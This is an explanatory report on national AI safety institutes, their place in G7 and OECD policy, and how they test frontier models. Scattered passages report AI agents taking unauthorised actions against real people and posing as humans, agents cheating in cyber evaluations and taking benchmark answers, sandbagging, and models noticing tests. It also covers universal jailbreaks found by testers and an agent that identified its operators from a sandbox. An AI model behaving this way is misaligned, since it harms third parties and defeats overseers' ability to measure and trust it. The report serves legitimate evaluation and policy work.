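# National AI safety institutes and what they can contribute to policy at the G7 and the OECD

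## What are national AI safety institutes, the G7 and the OECD?

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise their governments on the risks. They focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model, or a system built on it, can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The first two institutes, in the United Kingdom and the United States, date from November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies, though not all ten members have a full institute. Some of the bodies no longer have "safety" in their names.

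The G7 and the OECD are much older than the institutes. The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of rich democracies whose leaders and ministers meet to agree common positions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a treaty organisation in Paris that collects data, compares national policies and writes standards for its members. Neither tests AI models, but both have taken on AI risk work that depends on knowing what models can do. The institutes hold much of what governments know about those capabilities.

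Even a scientifically sound finding is an actionable output only if it bears on a specific decision, reaches someone in time who has the power to make that decision, and is strong enough to change it. Whether the institutes' findings meet these conditions depends partly on whom the institutes answer to, what powers they hold and which governments attend which meetings.

### From Bletchley to San Diego

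*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the model for national AI safety institutes to the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with about £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park that November. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier" of AI, with particular concern for cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024.

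Araujo and colleagues called these three the first wave. All were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and none had regulatory powers. They did research, helped write standards and connected governments with companies, and evaluations were part of all this work. Critics were already complaining that the institutes were too specialised, duplicated the work of standards bodies and were too close to industry to be impartial. The study also suggested that France might begin a second wave more focused on innovation. A shift of that kind followed, and it included the first wave. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

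Governments agreed to link the institutes at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Germany, Italy and Australia were among the signatories. Australia had no institute at the time and did not announce one until late 2025. Its industry minister, Tim Ayres, then described the new body as a commitment Australia had made in Seoul, according to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

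The launch followed in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as first chair, as the Kenya News Agency reported. In its mission statement the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems;
- common best practices for testing, possibly with joint exercises;
- shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results;
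- the inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

The wording is cautious. Members "plan" to do these things, in line with their mandates, and would share results from their domestic evaluations "as appropriate". They did not commit to sharing any findings or to acting on them.

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted that the new name omits "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

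Britain and the United States, the two countries with the largest testing capacity, describe the group somewhat differently. British officials stress public trust, which they consider necessary for AI adoption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the American centre, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its centre had founded the Network and takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Both descriptions allow shared work on measurement, but neither commits the group to a common view of which risks call for government action. The members have since run joint tests and written guidance together.

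The UK is the coordinator for 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. After a further meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the same ten members as at the launch.

### What the ten members do

The members have different remits despite their common label. The table gives each body's position at the end of 2026, with funding where a figure is public. The funding figures cover different periods and some are several years old, so they cannot be used to rank the institutes exactly.

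| Member | Body | Parent | Main job | Legal powers over developers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing; support for regulators | None of its own | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research, largely through grants | None | C$50 million (announced 2024) |
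| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Enforcement; codes of practice; evaluation | Yes, under the EU's AI Act | €46.5 million to set up (2024) |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Coordination of existing state bodies | None | No figure |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Guidance and standards; coordination between ministries | None | No figure |
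| Kenya | No dedicated institute known | Special Envoy for Technology attended the launch | Policy and diplomacy | None known | No figure |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority; Nanyang Technological University as host | Research and testing methods | None | US$37 million to set up the centre (2022) |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | Testing and research | None; the ministry enforces the AI law | No figure |
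| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Testing and research; coordinator of the Network | None | About A$460 million in the 2025 spending review |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Testing for national-security risks; voluntary standards | None | US$10 million a year |

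The Australian figure comes from an official list of budget measures in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Araujo and colleagues collected the figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore in 2024. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, converted the British figure, and the American one is from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Associated Press puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly US$80 million a year for the UK. The US, which has most of the leading AI companies, thus spends far less on its institute than the UK does. Even the British budget is small compared with industry spending. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the ADM+S Centre.

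Testing is the core of the British and American bodies. NIST's current list of tasks for the US centre, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes:

- voluntary agreements with developers;
- unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assessments of rival countries' systems, including the search for hidden backdoors;
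- help for industry in developing voluntary standards.

Another of the centre's tasks, directly relevant to the G7 and the OECD, is to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A US expert who presents test results at an international meeting therefore also has the job of discouraging other governments from using them to justify such regulation.

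The centre cannot compel a company to submit a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework that lets developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order expressly rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in November 2026 would make reviews compulsory for the models it covers, but developers would give access to the National Security Agency rather than to CAISSI.

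The US centre is also the least settled of the ten. When the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the centre's name in 2025, it complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, in a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The centre got its present name after Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com report about the same change at NASA, notes that the legal definition of AI did not change, so the new wording is not evidence of a change in what the centre tests.

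Changes of leadership matter more than the name. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, the Associated Press reported in November, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report from the news site The Information of a plan to move three senior officials there. Both stories rest on unnamed sources, but both describe the centre's staff moving closer to the White House.

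Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect closeness to the president to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A finding that reaches the White House quickly is more likely to affect an American decision, but foreign governments have more reason to doubt it if they cannot tell who edited it.

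The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but CAISSI helped to develop ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which NIST and two security agencies issued on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Congress may yet make the centre more secure. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), though a committee vote is only an early step.

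The EU's AI Office is a different kind of body, with regulatory powers that mainly concern general-purpose AI models. It can demand information from the developers of these models and fine them. National authorities police most AI systems, so Araujo and colleagues overstated the Office's reach when they wrote in 2024 that it regulates the whole AI market in the Union. The Office also has a unit for AI safety and represents the EU in the Network. It is the only one of the ten that can, in principle, issue a legal order based on a test result without handing the matter to another agency.

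The French and Japanese institutes mainly coordinate other government bodies. France's institute, INESIA, has no laboratory of its own and brings together existing state bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the metrology laboratory. Japan's institute connects many ministries and agencies and publishes guides on how to evaluate AI. Canada's institute spends much of its money on outside research. Singapore's government gave the role of safety institute to a university centre it had funded since 2022 to work on trustworthy technology.

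Australia shows how long a member of the Network can take to become able to test models. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* lists three goals: to analyse and test new models and applications, to support regulators and agencies, and to shape safe AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. In a briefing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) expected in-house testing of frontier models to begin by 30 April 2026, almost two years after the Seoul commitment. AAP's *AI on a budget* reports that a Senate committee heard the institute would run on a fraction of its counterparts' funding. Ayres defended the institute's capability and said its features would be comparable to those of its peers.

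Kenya is even further from the British model, as it has no known office that could produce findings on AI safety. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported that Philip Thigo, the country's Special Envoy for Technology, represented it there and that Kenya was the network's only African member. In June 2026 the Kenyan cabinet created a standing committee on AI, which could receive such findings. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a body to steer the national strategy and coordinate policy.

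### How the G7 works

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU also takes part in its meetings but isn't one of the seven. The group began in the 1970s as a way for leaders to discuss the world economy. It is still an informal forum, with no founding treaty, budget or permanent secretariat.

One country holds the G7 presidency each calendar year. It chooses the priorities, drafts the texts and hosts the meetings, so a subject that is a priority one year can get less attention the next. Japan held the presidency in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026; the United States is next, in 2027. During the year, ministers for fields such as digital affairs and industry meet and issue their own statements. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, negotiate the text for the annual summit, and all seven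 members must accept the wording.

The G7's statements are political commitments that no court can enforce, and a government that ignores one risks at most its reputation. The G7 can bring a subject to the attention of heads of government and settle on common language that national officials then use at home. It did this for AI in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process, in which members agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

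Because the G7 has no staff of its own, it has trouble following up on texts such as the Hiroshima code. Its members have therefore turned to the OECD, which runs the questionnaire in which companies describe how they follow the code.

An institute has no seat at the G7, so it must work through its own government. It can brief the minister or the sherpa and advise the officials who draft a statement. If a test result arrives after officials have finalized the text, it must wait for another meeting, perhaps under a presidency with different interests.

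### How the OECD works

The OECD was founded in 1961 and had 38 member countries in 2024. Unlike the G7, it has a permanent secretariat, whose several thousand staff gather statistics, write reports and prepare meetings. National officials do most of the negotiating in committees, each of which covers one policy field. The Council, on which every member country has a seat, oversees the committees and normally decides by consensus. The Digital Policy Committee and its working party on AI governance handle most of the OECD's work on AI.

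The OECD Council's two main legal instruments are Decisions, which bind the members that vote for them, and Recommendations, which are not legally binding. Governments that adhere to a Recommendation are still expected to try to carry it out, and the secretariat reports on how far they have done so. The OECD's work on AI rests on a Recommendation that the Council adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. It sets out principles for trustworthy AI, such as robustness, transparency and accountability, and advises governments. The OECD has no test laboratory and cannot order a developer to submit a model for testing. Its strength lies in definitions and comparable data, which many governments use in their own rules.

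The Global Partnership on AI includes countries outside the OECD. Canada and France developed the idea within the G7, and fifteen founding members launched the partnership in 2020 to bring governments and outside experts together on practical AI projects. In July 2024 the members merged it with the OECD's AI work. The combined partnership started with 44 member countries: the OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

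The OECD gives an institute more ways to contribute than the G7 does, but they take longer. The institute's specialists can join expert groups, comment on drafts and supply methods or data to the secretariat over several years. This work usually produces a report or a definition, so it suits lasting questions about measurement better than an urgent warning about one model.

### Overlapping memberships

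Five G7 countries belong to the Network: Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy do not appear on its published list, although both signed the Seoul statement. As EU members they have an indirect link through the AI Office, but neither brings a national institute to the Network's meetings. When the G7 negotiates a statement on AI risk, Germany and Italy must rely on the EU, on other national agencies or on their partners' results.

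The overlap with the OECD is wider. Seven of the Network's members are OECD countries: the five above, Australia and South Korea. The EU takes part in the OECD's work without being a full member. Singapore and Kenya are not members, but Singapore takes part in the OECD's AI work as a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI. Kenya was not among the 44 countries at the time of the merger.

Some important governments are missing from more than one of these groups. India announced a safety institute in January 2025 and belongs to the Global Partnership, but it is not on the Network's list. China, which signed the Bletchley declaration and whose companies build some of the strongest models outside the United States, belongs to none of the three groups. The US centre nevertheless tests Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which NIST lists among its 2026 assessments.

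## How does an institute test an AI model, and what does a result show?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years and has published enough about its methods for an outsider to follow a test from start to finish. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was AISI's first public overview of the results. In 2026, AISI published detailed results for individual models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in a simulated cyberattack.

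### From the question to the published result

An evaluation starts with a risk, such as cyberattacks, and a question narrow enough to test. Testers can work with "Can this model take over a small company's network without human help, once it has access?", but "Is this model dangerous?" is too broad. In a paper on priorities for the Network, summarised by the AI Security Institute, the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited time and computing power to settle first what decision the test will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. INESIA then advises them to begin with light tests and go deeper only where they find a signal.

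The institute then needs access to the model. Britain relies on voluntary agreements under which developers give AISI access before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI usually works through an API, a connection over which it sends prompts and receives answers without holding the model. It tests a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its development. The developer may release a later checkpoint, or the same one with different safeguards, and may update the model after release. Officials therefore need to know which version a test result applies to.

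AISI uses two main kinds of task to test for cyber risk. Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, often as a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a vulnerable system. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which the model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The two kinds of task can give different results. In 2026, AISI tested an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the narrow tasks, but like Opus 4.5, which was three months older, on the ranges.

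In chemistry and biology, the institute uses sets of open-ended questions, longer written tasks and studies with human participants. It also gives the questions to human experts so that it can compare a model's score with theirs. People with doctorates or similar experience scored only 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions, so a model that answers half of them correctly outscores the experts.

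Testers then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. A model given only a bare instruction may fail at something it could do with better tools. Much of the work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands, use other programs and divide up a long job. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved one needed. (Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to budget its work.) The model itself did not change, so an institute that skipped this work would have underestimated its ability.

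A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. The Trends Report typically used ten attempts per task. AISI calculates a success rate for each task and estimates the uncertainty from how much these rates vary across tasks. More repeats make the rate for each task more precise, but they don't make up for a small number of tasks.

Scoring is simple when the model has to find a hidden text, because it either finds it or does not, but written work is harder to score. AISI has other AI models grade laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means that the protocol lacks an essential component. It also checked in a real laboratory that selected protocols were feasible. The institute says the reliability of automatic graders is a significant focus of its work on methods.

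An automatic scorer may count a run as a success even if the model reached the goal through a shortcut that the testers didn't intend. Testers therefore also read the logs, which record what the model did at each step. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The logs of long runs are too large for people to read in full, so the institute has released two open-source tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help evaluators find the relevant passages.

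Evaluators can also find behaviour in the logs that they did not set out to test and that success rates would not show. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during routine cyber tests, The Indian Express reported. One agent created fake online identities to pose as a human. The actions failed and the institute stopped them, according to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

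AISI then tells developers about the weaknesses it finds in their safeguards so that they can fix them. Within government, officials use the institute's cyber results to prepare, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses, uses them in its work.

The public sees only part of this testing. AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and the Trends Report combines results without naming models or companies. Canada's institute takes a similar position in a paper for the Network, also summarised by the AI Security Institute. The paper argues for maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method, but would hold back hazardous datasets and insights into how to break safeguards. This is sensible, but another government often cannot repeat a test from the published account as a result.

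The institute also leaves policy conclusions to others. The Trends Report is "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Officials who read it learn how fast models in general are improving, but not which developer to contact or what to ask for.

### Capabilities, safeguards and tendencies

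Institutes test what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what it tends to do without being instructed to. Each kind of test supports different conclusions, and officials who confuse them can easily draw the wrong one.

In a capability test, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If the model completes a task and the logs contain no sign of cheating, it can do that task under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Even a success is only weak evidence of likely harm, because a real attacker also needs skill, equipment and motive.

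Uplift studies address the question of harm more directly by measuring how much a model changes what people can do. In one, AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for work with viruses. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is good evidence that the models help beginners plan such work. A written plan is still far from a weapon, although AISI also reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

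To test a model's safeguards, testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's rules forbid. A jailbreak is a method of getting past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of malicious request. By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but some took much longer to find than others. An expert needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and the institute often found it much easier to break safeguards in other areas.

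A successful attack in a safeguard test proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can act on it at once. If the testers find no weakness, the system may still be insecure, because another attacker may find a way that they missed. A forbidden answer isn't always dangerous, because it may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. AISI found almost no relationship between general capability and resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), so officials can't assume that more capable models are better protected. Safeguard tests matter less for open-weight models, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards, and the results of capability tests are a better guide to the risk.

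A model may be able to do something without tending to do it. Between 2023 and 2025, success rates on AISI's self-replication tasks, which test skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60%, but the institute had no evidence that models were trying to do this spontaneously. To study tendencies, testers put a model in a realistic situation and watch what it does without being told to misbehave. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is a useful warning to anyone who plans to let the model work unsupervised, but the rate in a simulation does not predict the rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose situations in which misbehaviour was possible and would be visible.

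### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The test of Claude Mythos Preview mainly measured capability. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the UK institute (AISI) published its results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then ran it on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. An attack on this network takes 32 steps, from a first survey to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per run.

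Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos succeeded twice as often in this test, but ten runs per model are few, and the true success rates could be quite different.

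A 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how different. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval is a suitable version for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives a centre of 35.6% and a margin of 24.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, the centre is 57.2% and the margin is 26.0 points, so the interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

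| Model | Results published | Complete runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 overlap between 31% and 60%, so the two models could both have a true success rate of 50%, for example. If two models each succeeded half the time, they would still differ by three or more successes in about one in four such comparisons. An official who wanted to put stricter controls on the newer Mythos than on GPT-5.5 could not justify doing so with these scores alone.

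The overlap means that the test was too small to show whether the two models are equally capable. An institute would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per run, that could take 4 billion tokens per model for a single range.

Other results can help when there are too few complete runs to compare two versions of a model. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Together with the higher score on the first range, this makes it more likely that the model really improved. The average number of steps also helps, because it reflects the difference between a run that stops at step 5 and one that stops at step 30, while a count of complete runs does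 not.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to warn businesses doesn't need to rank the models. Three complete runs show that the attack is possible, and an attacker may be able to try again after a failure. Even if the true rate were only 11%, the lower end of the interval, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about two times in three. At 30%, they would do so 97% of the time. AISI drew a similarly limited conclusion, that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. It advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs. The result supports that advice well, and the advice would be the same if the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good.

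The intervals cover only random variation between repeated runs on this one simulated network. They do not account for how much better or worse the models might do on a different network or with a different scaffold. The uncertainty about real attacks is therefore wider than the intervals in the table.

### Where the errors come from

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI's Trends Report says that the institute often lacks the access needed to train a model further for a test, doesn't give models the maximum computing power and doesn't always build a special scaffold. On the cyber range, Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the testers' limit of 100 million tokens. The institute expects that it would have gone further with more tokens, and a well-funded attacker would have no reason to stop at that limit.

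A low limit can still be useful because it lets testers compare new models with old ones. AISI gives every model only 2.5 million tokens per narrow task when it estimates long-term trends. It uses these tasks to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. These figures are good for tracking change under fixed conditions, but they're a poor guide to the most a model can do. The institute reported later in 2026 that raising the limit also affects how fast the most capable models seem to improve.

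The time horizons are also limited by a shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks in the narrow suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the whole suite and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks. Among the newer models, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers removed the limit. The suite can therefore show that these models have passed a certain level, but not by how much.

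The speed of progress is hard to state exactly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and the Trends Report gave the same figure in December. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. It published that estimate in May, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already beaten the faster trend, and it did not know whether the two models marked a new trend or a one-off jump. The February estimate depends little on any single model, since leaving one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Officials can rely on the direction of the trend, but a plan based on the public figure from December would have assumed much slower progress than AISI was measuring two months later.

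A test result could be wrong because the model recognises that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in use, or it may deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. To see whether they also do it unprompted, the institute used an automatic monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests. It found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

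If the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were a fair sample, zero cases in 2,700 would put the true rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The first condition is doubtful because the monitor reads the model's answers and written reasoning, and AISI says that models may be sandbagging in ways it cannot detect. Another method looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. It worked well on small models, but both methods became less accurate when researchers tried them on a larger model with a more complex task.

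It is also hard to hide a test from the model. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. An agent that can do this may also be able to tell that it is being tested.

The last main error, by contrast, makes an attack look easier than it would be. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. For these reasons, AISI says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These would be more realistic and also hard enough to separate the best models from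 each other, which the undefended ranges will soon no longer do.

Weak elicitation makes the result understate what a model can do, and missing defences make it overstate this, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. A bank with a good security team should worry most about what happens when defenders are present, and the published runs provide little evidence about that. The simulation is much closer to reality for a small firm with old software and nobody watching the network.

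Better tests of finished models would still come too late for risks that now emerge during development. On 12 October 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, after the prime minister committed in September to work towards principles and standards for secure and transparent AI development. The institute warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems.

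According to The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in one of its internal cyber tests had exploited weaknesses in the test environment and taken benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the models involved was unreleased, so a check shortly before release would have come too late to prevent this. AISI wants to develop new technical practices and controls with the industry, and these could later inform formal standards. It is not asking for powers to impose them, so developers can decide whether to adopt them.

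## Can institutes in different countries produce results that governments can compare?

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published results for the same model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks, and the institutes had run "separate but complementary tests". Two teams that run different tests are more likely to find a weakness, which helps the developer. But a government that receives both reports can't use one to check the figures in the other. Even if the institutes had run the same test, they could have got different numbers without either making a mistake.

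### How testers' choices change a score

Before a test starts, testers write the instructions, choose the language, and decide which tools and how many tokens the model may use. They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Afterwards they have a person or another AI model judge the answers, and apply a rule that turns several attempts at each task into one score.

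The scoring rule alone can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, an institute gives Models X and Y ten attempts at each of the same ten tasks. Model X solves five tasks on every attempt and never solves the other five. Model Y solves eight tasks on three of the ten attempts each and never solves the other two.

| Scoring rule (invented data) | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
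| Share of all attempts that succeed | 50% | 24% |
| Share of tasks solved on most attempts | 50% | 0% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts | 50% | 57% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 50% | 80% |

The last two rows use a measure called pass@k, the chance that k attempts include at least one success. If a model has succeeded c times in n attempts at a task, the formula is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For each of the eight tasks that Model Y can solve, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The two unsolved tasks score zero, so the average across all ten is 57%.

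A company that wants a dependable assistant should prefer Model X, but a security official should worry more about Model Y, because an attacker can try again after a failure. If one institute reports the average and another reports pass@10, their governments will rank the models in opposite order from identical test runs.

### Three joint exercises

Members of the Network have run three joint exercises to learn how much such choices matter. The table draws on the reports of those exercises. The dates and leads of the two later exercises come from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

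| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Tests in October and November 2024 | First published 10 February 2025 | First published 17 July 2025 |
| Leads | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and UK | UK, Singapore and Japan |
| Other participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two for fraud and leaks, two for cyber; all unnamed |
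| Languages | 14, in one of the three benchmarks | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | For fraud and leaks: the same, without Cantonese and Malay but with Hindi |
| Items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 cyber tasks |

In the pilot, the three institutes used benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring method) for school mathematics, questions about a given text, and general knowledge in many languages. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members acknowledged that the first two were probably saturated, meaning that scores were already too high to separate good models. They used them anyway to learn how to work together. Their experts met every week and, according to NIST,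 documented choices such as the temperature setting. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported the main lesson, that even minor differences in method can affect the results.

The exercise on languages tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, and the participating institutes then judged the answers in the languages their staff knew. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

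Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reported that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, without revealing which was which. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Results were weak on jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the two models scored about 8% and 14% lower in English than in their best non-English language.

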